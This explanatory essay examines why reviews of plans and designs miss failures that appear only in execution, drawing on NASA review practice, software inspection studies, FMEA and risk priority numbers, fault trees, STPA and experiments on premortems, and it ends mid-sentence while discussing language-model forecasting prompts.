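# Why reviews of plans and designs miss failures that appear only in execution

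## What a review examines and what it cannot observe

In a design review, experts examine a plan or design, mostly from documents and calculations, and approve it, reject it or require changes. Engineers review spacecraft, bridges and software this way before anyone builds them, and governments and armies review policies and campaigns in a similar way. Reviewers catch many mistakes, but they miss some failures that arise only when people build, deploy or use the thing, because those failures depend on something the documents did not represent. Such a failure is called a *failure in execution*.

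Binary search, a textbook routine for finding an item in a sorted list, is a small example. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot hold the item, and repeats. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct and tested it for his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch (2006), a Google engineer, reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contains a bug. The program finds the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and dividing by two. But the integers it uses cannot exceed $2^{31}-1$, about 2.1 billion, so adding positions 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion gives a negative number. The program then looks for an entry at a negative position and, in Java, crashes. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. He wrote that lists of a billion entries, common at Google by 2006, were inconceivable in the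 1980s.

### Who reviews a design, and from what

NASA publishes its review procedure in detail, so it is a convenient example. Under *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's requirements for systems engineering, the technical team and "other knowledgeable participants" carry out each technical review. They assess progress, examine the trade-offs behind the design, look for weak or marginal areas and judge whether the project is ready for its next step. A project goes through several of these reviews, from the first concept to readiness for flight. At the Critical Design Review, the reviewers decide whether the detailed design is mature enough for full-scale fabrication, so it is the last major check before the money goes into hardware.

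The reviewers at that point have the specifications to build to and the analyses behind them, schematics, documents that define how the parts connect, stated operating limits, and the remaining margins of mass, power and memory. They also have a list of all single point failures (parts whose failure alone can cause serious harm), with the reasons for accepting each one. The package may also include a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail and what follows. Some of this evidence rests on physical work, since NASA also expects completed tests of material properties, and test units or simulations. But the finished system does not exist yet, so the reviewers are judging a description of it. The success criteria are worded accordingly, requiring that the design "is expected to meet the requirements with adequate margins".

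An independent board also reviews larger space flight projects. According to NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), senior managers convene the board, approve its members and screen them for conflicts of interest. The board gives advice but cannot impose requirements or direct the project. A separate official, the decision authority, signs the memo that closes the review, and can do so while problems remain open if the parties agree on a plan for dealing with them. Approval is therefore a judgement that the known problems are manageable.

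### Meeting the specification and suiting the world

Engineers check a design in two ways. Verification checks that it meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the world in which people will use the product. The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the difference in 1984 as two questions, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" (as worded in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* requires engineers to verify a product by producing objective evidence that it satisfies every "shall" statement in the requirements, and to validate it by showing that it works as its users expect in the intended environment.

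Reviewing documents works much better for verification than for validation. If a requirement states that a bracket shall carry a given load, the reviewer can compare that number with the result of the stress calculation. To validate the bracket, the reviewer would have to know what loads it will actually bear in use, and at design time has only somebody's description of them. Even when the product is finished, NASA has its teams validate it against a "baselined" set of stakeholder expectations, meaning one that the project has formally fixed. A team can therefore do both checks conscientiously and never encounter a condition that nobody wrote down.

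NASA advises teams to keep validating throughout development, using models when nothing else is available. It suggests that a project's success may depend on how often and how diligently the team validates early, while changing direction is still affordable. This helps when someone can recognise from a model that the specification is wrong, but it helps less when the specification and the model both omit the same condition.

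The binary search bug can be classified either way, depending on what Bentley's specification covered. If it covered every list that the programming language permits, his code never met it, and both the proof and the tests missed a verification error. If it covered only lists of the size people had in 1986, the code met it, and lists later outgrew it. In either case, a reader could have found the problem in the text by asking how large the two numbers being added could get, but nothing in the text gave the reader a reason to ask.

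### Finding a flaw and certifying that there is none

A critic can show that a plan is bad by finding one condition that the plan will meet and under which it fails seriously. A reviewer who approves the plan is asserting that no such condition exists, even among the conditions nobody has listed.

One long list was enough for Bloch to show that the old line of code was wrong. He was less sure that his repaired version was correct, writing "we strongly suspect so, but we don't know". To be certain, he wrote, a programmer would have to test every possible input, which is seldom feasible, and, for programs that run several processes at once, every internal state as well, which is practically impossible. His caution proved justified in 2008, when he added a correction because an engineer at Nokia had pointed out that the repair he first proposed for C and C++ relied on arithmetic whose result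 the C standard leaves undefined.

Approval is still evidence, and a little arithmetic gives an idea of how much. Let $p$ be the chance, before the review, that a design hides a serious flaw, and $d$ the chance that reviewers would catch the flaw if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance that the flaw is there anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 50% and $d$ at 80%, a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw to about 17%. But if the flaw depends on something absent from the documents, $d$ is close to zero, and the same review leaves the chance at about 50%. These numbers are illustrative, but the dependence on $d$ is general, so a clean review is reassuring only about flaws that these reviewers could have found from these documents.

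An objection is conclusive only once someone has demonstrated the flaw. Reviewers also raise false alarms, and a project could not build anything if it stopped for every conceivable flaw.

There are several routes by which $d$ can end up near zero:

- Parts that each work as intended can interact to produce a failure that belongs to none of them.
- The world can supply a load, a temperature or an input that nobody assumed.
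- People can use the product in ways that its designers neither intended nor expected.
- Somebody can change the design, the settings or the site after the reviewers have approved it.
- An organisation can notice a warning sign, accept it, and then accept the next one because it accepted the last.
- Opponents, customers or agencies can react to the plan and so alter the conditions under which it was supposed to work.

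Several of these overlap with a list that Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan (2020) drew up for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission in *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems*. They use "emergent failure" for a large disruption in which the combination of systems fails although no individual system does. The causes they name include couplings outside a system's control, threats beyond its "design window", and people who respond in completely unexpected ways when something breaks. They also separate failures that nobody could have imagined from failures that operators could have predicted but thought too unlikely to act on. Better imagination would help only with the first kind, because in the second somebody had the right scenario but gave it the wrong probability.

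### How many errors inspectors find

Software provides unusually good data on what reviewers catch, because later testing and use expose many of the errors they missed. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described the formal inspections IBM was using. A team of about four has fixed roles: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each member first studies the material alone. The team then meets for no more than two hours at a time. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every branch of the logic at least once, while the others look for errors and leave the repairs for later.

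Fagan's best-known figure is that inspectors found 82% of the errors that anyone found in a business program at the insurer Aetna. Two programmers wrote the program, which had eight modules and 4,439 statements, in 1975. Inspectors of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test exposed 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and the first six months of use exposed none. The inspections also saved time. The job took 46.5 programmer-days, including meetings, while the company's estimating program had predicted 62. In a case from systems programming, inspectors found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, before anyone ran the code.

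Reviewers can detect some of what a design leaves out. Most of the logic errors found in the Aetna program were missing logic rather than incorrect design. Inspectors worked from checklists with questions such as whether the design tests every unique value of an input. Such a question can expose a gap, but only of a kind that somebody has met before and put on the list.

Fagan was recommending the method, and he warned that his IBM results depended on many factors and were not representative of every situation. There is also a difficulty in the measure itself. He defined an inspection's efficiency as

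$$\frac{\text{errors found by the inspection}}{\text{total errors in the product before the inspection}} \times 100.$$

Nobody can count every error in a program. The published 82% is 38 errors out of 46 per thousand statements, and the 46 includes only errors that surfaced within six months of use. If another ten per thousand were still in the program, the true rate would be 38 out of 56, or 68%. An error like the one in Java's binary search, which took nine years to surface, would not have been counted. The published rate is therefore more likely too high than too low, and the errors it omits are those that appear only under rare conditions.

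*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers), the number of sessions (one or two), and whether the code's author had to repair known defects between sessions. None of these variations significantly changed how well inspectors detected defects, though some combinations made inspections take much longer. The trial had no group without inspections, so it compares ways of organising reviewers but cannot show how much reviewing helps. With only 88 inspections, it also does not rule out a modest benefit from larger teams.

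Porter and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure the detection rate directly, because nobody knows how many defects a piece of code contains. They tried to estimate the total with a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds $n_1$ defects, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are common to both, a simple estimate of the total is $n_1 n_2 / m$. For example, if two reviewers find 10 and 8 defects with 4 in common, the estimate is 20. At Lucent, the reviewers often found completely different defects, so $m$ was zero and the estimate was undefined. The researchers concluded that their data did not fit the method's assumptions and dropped it. Still, if two competent reviewers examine the same code and find no defects in common, they have probably not found nearly all of them.

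The same researchers summarise earlier work suggesting that reviewers find defects mainly by reading carefully on their own. In 50 design inspections, Lawrence Votta found that only about 5% of defects were first found in the group meeting, though Watts Humphrey had put the figure at about 25%. Some defects that reviewers had noticed while preparing never came up at the meeting.

Reviewers in these studies found a large share of the errors that eventually came to light, and found them early, when Fagan estimated that a repair costs a tenth to a hundredth of what it costs late in the project. He defines an error as anything that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or specified results, which in principle includes failures of validation. But the count depends on which errors testers and users happened to run into. The studies give no comparable rate for failures caused by changed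 conditions or by opponents' reactions.

### Why famous disasters mislead

Much of the evidence about failures in execution comes from accidents, which writers choose because something went wrong. Naghshbandi and colleagues, for example, searched a database of academic articles for case studies containing words such as "failure" and "unexpected", kept cases with a known cause, and narrowed a longlist of 13 to five exemplary ones. This was a reasonable way to study how such failures happen, but a search like that cannot return a plan that reviewers approved and that then worked. Naghshbandi and colleagues also cite the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's point that students of safety "rarely if ever" consider ordinary success.

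Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 plans, 200 of which contain a fatal flaw. They catch 160 of the flawed plans and approve the other 840 plans, 40 of which fail. A historian who collects the failures will find that reviewers approved every one, and may conclude that review is worthless, although it prevented four fifths of the potential failures. The 160 rejected plans were never carried out, so they left no failures to investigate. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known, also makes the 40 missed flaws seem easier to catch than they were. An accident report can establish how reviewers missed a particular flaw, often in convincing detail, but an estimate of how often that happens has to include the approved plans that worked.

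## How failure analysis on paper works and what it leaves out

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is among the most common analyses that engineers prepare for a design review. A good FMEA table lets reviewers catch flaws they would never notice in a drawing. But if the engineers overlook a failure when they fill in the table, the reviewers may well overlook it too.

The US military published failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and its aim has hardly changed since. *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) describes that aim as predicting failures, ranking them and dealing with the worst before releasing the design. Car makers now require FMEAs from their suppliers, and hospitals use them to examine how staff prescribe and give drugs.

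### An FMEA of a pump, a sensor and a controller

Suppose a factory keeps a corrosive cleaning fluid in an open tank. A sensor measures the level. A controller reads the sensor, starts a pump when the level is low, and stops it at the "full" mark.

The FMEA team takes each part in turn, writes down what it is supposed to do, and lists the ways in which it could fail to do it. Each of these is a failure mode. For each one, the team records the cause, the effect on the whole system and any safeguard that already exists, and then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection (D) is how hard it would be to notice the failure in time to prevent the harm, so a 10 means that nobody would notice. With invented scores, and without the columns for causes and safeguards, part of the table might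 look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reading sticks at "low" | Pump keeps running, tank overflows | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Pump | Delivers slightly too little | Tank fills a little late | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |
| Controller | Does not send "stop" | Tank overflows | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Pump | Keeps running after "stop" | Tank overflows | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
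| Pump | Does not start | Tank runs empty, production stops | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

The product in the last column is the risk priority number (RPN). The team starts with the row that has the highest RPN, changes the design and scores the row again. Here it might add a float switch near the rim that cuts the pump's power through its own contact. This switch is an interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action independently of the main controls. It would catch a stuck sensor before the tank overflowed, so the team lowers the detection score in the first row from 7 to 2, and the RPN falls from 189 to 54.

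### What is wrong with the risk priority number

In this table, a slightly weak pump ranks above a controller that cannot stop the pump, although only the controller's failure could burn somebody. This happens because the team multiplied scores that are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Scores can be far out of proportion to the frequencies and probabilities they represent. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) gives the full scale used by a German radiotherapy department. An occurrence score of 2 means once a year and a 4 means once a month, so the score doubles while the frequency rises twelvefold. Raising the detection score from 1 to 2 doubles the risk priority number (RPN), but the chance of missing the failure rises twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. Raising it from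 8 to 9 increases the RPN by only an eighth, while the chance rises from 20% to 50%.

The range of possible results is also misleading. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, so 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. The highest product is 1,000 and the next is 900. Twenty-four combinations give 120. One is 10 × 6 × 2, which may be a frequent threat to life that is easy to detect, and another is 2 × 6 × 10, which may be a frequent nuisance that nobody would detect. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) makes the same criticisms and calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

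In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the RPN in a joint handbook, which the American trade body AIAG (2019) announced as the first international guide to FMEA. The team still gives the same three scores, but looks up their combination in a table to get an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Of the 1,000 combinations, Kornek and Bert count 318 as High, 214 as Medium and 468 as Low. According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, a High row needs an improvement or a written justification for leaving the design alone. The tank example now has a much more sensible order, with the stuck sensor rated High, the controller Medium and the weak pump Low.

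Two simulations compared how much work the RPN and Action Priority create. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores and found that acting on every combination rated High or Medium required about as many improvements as acting on every RPN of 100 or more. Kornek and Bert, who used different thresholds and more realistic scores, found that Action Priority required 1.7 further actions per failure mode, compared with 3.6 for the RPN. Neither simulation can show whether teams fix the right failures, because the simulated failures are only sets of numbers. The Action Priority table corrects the arithmetic, but the team still has to think of a failure and score it.

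### Two hospital teams analyse the same process

Shebl (2010) tested how much the result depends on the team in her doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. She recruited 14 staff from an English hospital trust and divided them into two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both teams analysed how the hospitals prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, which can damage the kidneys. They had the same instructions and facilitators, and each met four times for 90 minutes.

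The teams described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the teams gave none of these the same RPN. For a dose given at the wrong time, one team's RPN was 100 and the other's was 576. The teams' top five failures were also completely different, so one team had not simply scored everything higher, which would have left the ranking unchanged. If the trust had acted on every RPN of 168 or more, it would have addressed three failures on one list and 34 on the other.

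The overlap can also be used to estimate how many failures both teams missed. Porter and colleagues tried an animal-counting formula on software reviewers. The formula is $n_1 n_2/m$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of entries they share. Here it gives $50 \times 50/17$, or about 147 failures, while the two teams together listed a little over 80. The estimate is rough because it depends on all failures being equally easy to find, which is doubtful, and because Shebl sometimes had to match one entry with two or three on the other list. Still, if both lists had been nearly complete, they should have overlapped more.

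Shebl, Franklin and Barber then compared the lists with the trust's incident reports. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents with the two drugs, and the teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of them. Of the nine they missed, two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body and seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Both teams had listed checks that staff might fail to make, but neither had listed a patient never getting the drug. Kornek and Bert's template for radiotherapy deliberately leaves out omissions, because they assumed that staff carry out every step.

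With only 22 incidents, the true share that the teams could foresee might be anywhere from well under half to above three quarters. Hospital staff also do not report every incident, so the reports are an imperfect standard. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the people who reported similar incidents expected about one a year. Because of the underreporting, it is hard to know whether the teams' estimates were too high. But unreported incidents cannot explain why the teams did not foresee omitted doses.

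Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, advise hospitals not to use the scores to set priorities, but think teams should still map the process together. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, also found that different ways of combining team members' scores can change the ranking. They favour discussing the scores until the team agrees, partly because members learn from the debate. Hospitals may not have time for this work. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in paediatric care in which staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight and dropped seven because the participants were too busy.

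### The same table in industry

Engineers have more practice with the method than hospital staff, but they also produce poor tables. Perreault and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which McKinney checked FMEAs from nine vendors for seven deficiencies, such as missing failure causes and careless severity scores. Every vendor's work had some of them, and at least one vendor's had all seven, although the contracts included a military standard that addressed each deficiency.

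Perreault and Gallegos (2026), in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), present four rows from a large maker of medical devices. In one, the team foresaw that software for steadying a moving image might crash because the processor was too slow. It scored the failure 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 1 for detection, the best possible, because engineers were going to test the software with extreme images. Their product, the RPN, was 40, and the company accepted the risk. The tests proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the problem in a later release. A detection score of 10 would have made the RPN 400. The team had foreseen the right failure but gave full credit to a test that nobody had yet run.

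In another row, the "failure" was that an overheated system shuts down, as its designers intended. A third concerned screen controls that the company was reusing from earlier products. The team called this row a "paperwork exercise" because they knew before filling it in that it would change nothing. Perreault and Gallegos extend that phrase to industrial FMEA in general, but four rows from one company, chosen to illustrate known problems, are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They argue more convincingly that the company required these analyses early, when changes are cheap, but before the engineers had settled the details that a useful row needs.

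### Two failures at once

Even a complete and carefully scored FMEA usually treats failures one at a time. Barsalou lists this among the method's weaknesses: analysts do not consider failures that result from several events together. The reason is largely the number of combinations. A system of 100 parts with three failure modes each has 300 single failures. The number of pairs in which two different parts fail is

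$$\binom{100}{2}\times 3^2 = 44{,}550,$$

and the number of triples is

$$\binom{100}{3}\times 3^3 = 4{,}365{,}900.$$

At one minute per combination, checking the pairs would take one engineer about 19 working weeks, and checking the triples would take about 35 years. Most combinations are harmless, so the difficulty is finding the few that are not.

Better prompts may help analysts find failures. In *Empirical Consideration of Predicting Chain Failure Modes in Product Structures* (2011), Otsuka, Takiguchi and colleagues asked two groups of 14 engineering students to look for failures in the front wheel of a motorbike. One group used ordinary FMEA. The other used a method the researchers had revised, in which the analyst compares the new design with a proven one, assumes that a part has failed, and considers whether this changes the conditions for its neighbours. The researchers checked whether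 students found a particular chain, in which a bolt inside the mudguard works loose, the wheel tilts in a bend, and the head of the bolt rubs against the tyre. Four of the students using FMEA found it, compared with 11 of those using the revised method. Students using the revised method also found more chains on average, 2.57 against 1.36.

The difference is large, but the researchers were testing their own method on a failure they had selected, and they judged the answers themselves. The students also worked unsupervised for up to two weeks, so one group may have spent longer on the task.

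Fault trees are an older way to reduce the number of combinations. The analyst begins with one unwanted event and works back to the causes that could produce it, joining them with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all are necessary. For the tank with its new float switch, the tree looks like this:

```
Tank overflows
└─ AND
   ├─ Normal controls do not stop the pump
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Sensor sticks at "low"             1 in 1,000
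   │     ├─ Controller does not send "stop"    1 in 2,000
   │     └─ Pump keeps running after "stop"    1 in 2,000
   └─ Float switch does not cut the power      1 in 1,000
```

The numbers are invented chances that each thing goes wrong at any one filling of the tank. For rare events joined by OR, the analyst can simply add the chances, which gives 1 in 500 that the normal controls fail. For AND, the analyst multiplies, and gets

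$$\frac{1}{500}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{500{,}000}.$$

If the factory fills the tank ten times a day, it should expect an overflow about once in 137 years.

The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. But suppose that the sensor also has a float, that both floats sit in the same fluid, which leaves a sticky deposit, and that a fifth of each device's failures happen because the deposit has jammed both at once. Such a common-cause failure happens at $0.2 \times 1/1{,}000$, or 1 in 5,000 fillings, and causes an overflow without a second fault. The factory should now expect an overflow about every 16 months, which is about 100 times the earlier risk, even though each device fails as often as before.

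An FMEA team could have listed "deposit" as a cause in both the sensor's row and the switch's row and still have missed that one deposit could jam both. When the team lowered the sensor's detection score from 7 to 2, it assumed the switch would work while the sensor was stuck. But if the sensor has jammed, the chance that the switch has jammed too is about one in five, because the same deposit may have reached it.

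Analysts who suspect a common cause can add it to the tree as a separate event. They then need an estimate of how often it happens, which is harder to get than a failure rate for a single float. The tree omits any cause that analysts don't think of or choose to exclude. A fault tree for the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, for example, excluded software errors.

### Accidents in which nothing has failed

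Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly for accidents in which every part works as specified. The analyst first identifies the harm to avoid (here, a worker burned by the fluid) and the condition that could lead to it (fluid leaving the tank). The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In this diagram, the controller sends "start" and "stop" to the pump, the sensor reports the fluid level to the controller, and an operator can switch the controller to manual.

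The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be dangerous:

- The controller does not send "stop" when the tank is full.
- It sends "start" when the tank is already full.
- It sends "stop" too late.
- It lets "start" remain in force for too long.

The last step is to work out what could cause each of these. Some causes are ordinary failures already in the FMEA, such as the stuck sensor, but others involve no failure. Suppose the sensor averages its readings to smooth out ripples, as its specification requires, so its readings reach the controller 30 seconds late. The pump, also working to specification, raises the level by 2 millimetres a second. The fluid would rise 60 millimetres past the "full" mark before the controller reacts, but the rim is only 50 millimetres above the mark, so the fluid would overflow.

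With the float switch in place, the tank would not overflow at once. The switch would stop the pump at every filling instead of the controller, and if nobody noticed, it would be the only protection left. The chance of an overflow at each filling would then be the chance that the switch fails, 1 in 1,000. That is 500 times the fault tree's figure and means an overflow about every 100 days. The analysis leads to a requirement that the controller must allow for the sensor's delay when stopping the pump.

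An attentive FMEA team could have listed "reports the level late" as a failure mode of the sensor. STPA's advantage is that it directs the analyst to the timing of every command, including commands between parts that work. Researchers who compared the methods directly reached different conclusions about how much this helps. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, one of which controls train doors. They identified more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA, but beginners needed more time for it. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to one collision avoidance system for cars and obtained similar results. Because the first study used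 students and the second covered a single system, neither settles how experienced teams would do on a large project.

STPA also depends on its analyst. An analyst who leaves the sensor's delay out of the model is unlikely to find the late "stop", and one who forgets the operator will not consider what happens when the controller is in manual mode. Two teams could draw different diagrams of the same plant, much as Shebl's two teams listed different failures.

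Critics also object that STPA gives no probabilities. A manager who can make only one change gets a list of scenarios, with no indication of whether the sticky deposit is more urgent than the late "stop". Leveson answers that nobody has sound probabilities for design errors in software or for an operator's decisions, so putting numbers on them creates false confidence. The tank example supports her to some extent, since the tree's figure was too low by a factor of 100 in one case and 500 in the other. But maintenance records can show how often floats jam, and an engineer can calculate how far the fluid rises in 30 seconds. Analysts can therefore use STPA to find scenarios and then estimate the likelihood of those they have data on.

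## Premortems and the evidence that they help

Engineers can put a failure into an FMEA table or an STPA diagram only if they think of it and are willing to mention it. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem largely because people on a project often think of a problem but keep quiet about it. In a premortem, team members assume that their plan has already failed and write down why. The exercise usually takes half a day or less, and many psychologists recommend it. But few experiments have tested it, and most of them measure what people think of a plan rather than how the plan turns out.

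### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the team has recorded them all.
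5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear site, adopted the method soon after Klein's article appeared. In 2017 their industry group, the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), published a guide called *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. In its procedure, the facilitator describes a failure so complete that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. Everyone then writes in silence for up to 20 minutes, so that the most talkative members do not lead the others. The whole team works out a response to each risk before leaving. The guide also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

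Klein's main reason for declaring the failure a fact is social. At an ordinary meeting, someone who doubts a plan has to contradict colleagues and may seem disloyal, but in a premortem the doubter is only answering the leader's question. Criticism can even become a way to impress people. McDermott (2023), on a blog of the research organisation MITRE, recalls that in an early premortem led by Klein, she felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged there.

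The other reason is *prospective hindsight*, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. Klein argues that this helps people find causes. A team asked what might go wrong can answer "delays" and move on, but a team asked why the project failed has to explain how it happened. In one premortem at a very large company, an executive explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project by saying that interest had waned when the chief executive retired. People find it easy to explain events they know have happened, which is also part of hindsight bias, and a premortem uses this tendency before the event.

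### Thirty per cent more reasons

Klein's article includes the often-repeated statistic that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He took it from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They varied whether people explained an event as past or future, and whether its outcome was certain. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

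So the popular claim is wrong about what the 30% measures, which is the number of reasons people list. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list 13, but the extra three could all be mistaken or trivial. To find out whether people identify causes correctly, the researchers would have had to compare the reasons with the known causes of real events. The error has spread through Klein's article, which the Savannah River guide cites for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

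Whether a premortem produces more reasons a plan might fail depends on what people would have done instead. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared premortems with asking people to describe the worst case. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan and gave more reasons with the premortem. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team might learn something from using both.

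### Lower confidence

The most consistent finding about premortems is that they make people less sure of their plans. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of five procedures. Collins reports that a premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The researchers attributed this both to treating the failure as certain and to focusing on the reasons for it. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group.

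Klein was testing his own method, though an independent team might well have found the same. A bigger limitation is that the students only assessed the plan. Their confidence ratings can't show whether the plan was worse than they had thought, which would make losing confidence an improvement, or whether their solutions would work, which would justify regaining it.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott used a more familiar plan, in which a university responds to a possible security breach by giving everybody five days to change their email password. Among 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The reported effect size, 0.81 standard deviations, is large by the usual conventions. A second experiment found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group,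 but with only 43 students it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The largest studies also found that people who did a premortem blamed more of the outcome on the weather, bad luck and other things outside their control. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) recruited 2,345 people online, most of whom predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, or set themselves health goals. A small pilot used anagrams. Some participants did a premortem, imagining that they had done badly and listing at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome that wasn't described as good or bad, or did neither. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people who did them were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results, such as doing research or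 changing a prediction.

Blaming outside causes is sometimes right. Somebody betting on a basketball game cannot affect the score, and many of the failures that reviewers miss come from conditions outside the plan. The lack of action is more worrying, because a premortem is supposed to lead to a better plan. However, these participants were individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals, with no project manager to collect the reasons and make changes. The findings may also be provisional, since Gandhi's CV (2024) still listed the three researchers' work on bias in "a popular debiasing strategy" as in progress.

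Listing more reasons for failure does not always lower confidence further. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after learning their grades. The students' judgements depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Somebody who struggles to find a twelfth reason for failure may therefore take the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. Klein asks people for every reason they can think of, so his procedure could sometimes have this effect.

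### Whether premortems catch real failures

A team can become less confident and list more risks without avoiding any failures. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) came closer than most research to testing whether the listed risks were the right ones. According to Collins's account, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six, which used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near its target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse.

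The plan came from a historical case in which people had overlooked serious risks, so a panel of senior academics could compare the teams' lists with those risks. The panel did not know which method each team had used. The premortem teams were better at identifying the overlooked risks. They also found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

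This is much better evidence than a confidence rating, but 101 people make at most 25 teams, and all the teams worked on the same plan. That plan was already known to contain a serious hidden problem, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a premortem would lead a team to weaken or abandon a sound plan.

The Michigan researchers tested the premortem on plans that people then carried out. About 50 army cadets, working in teams, did six timed field exercises. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the exercises and its usual way of evaluating plans for the rest. *Premortem light* reports that teams using the premortem made significantly fewer errors, had better plans and fixated less while solving problems, with no overall increase in course time. Comparing each team with itself removes the effect of differences in ability between teams. But there were only a few teams and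 the exercises were short, so the result may not apply to a project that several organisations spend years building.

A team might also do better after a premortem simply because somebody made it stop and think. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses what it expects, what results it wants, what could help or hinder it, and what it will do. They gave puzzles to 119 teams of three, some of which held a preview first, and concluded that previews are a promising way to improve performance and communication. They did not test a premortem, so their results don't show whether assuming failure would have added anything. The possibility that stopping to think explains the benefit is less of a concern for the cadets, who evaluated their plans in both conditions, than for an experiment that compares a premortem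 with an unrelated task.

Forecasts by language models are a stranger test, but they have the advantage that researchers can score the answers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts, one of which was a premortem. Forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the average of

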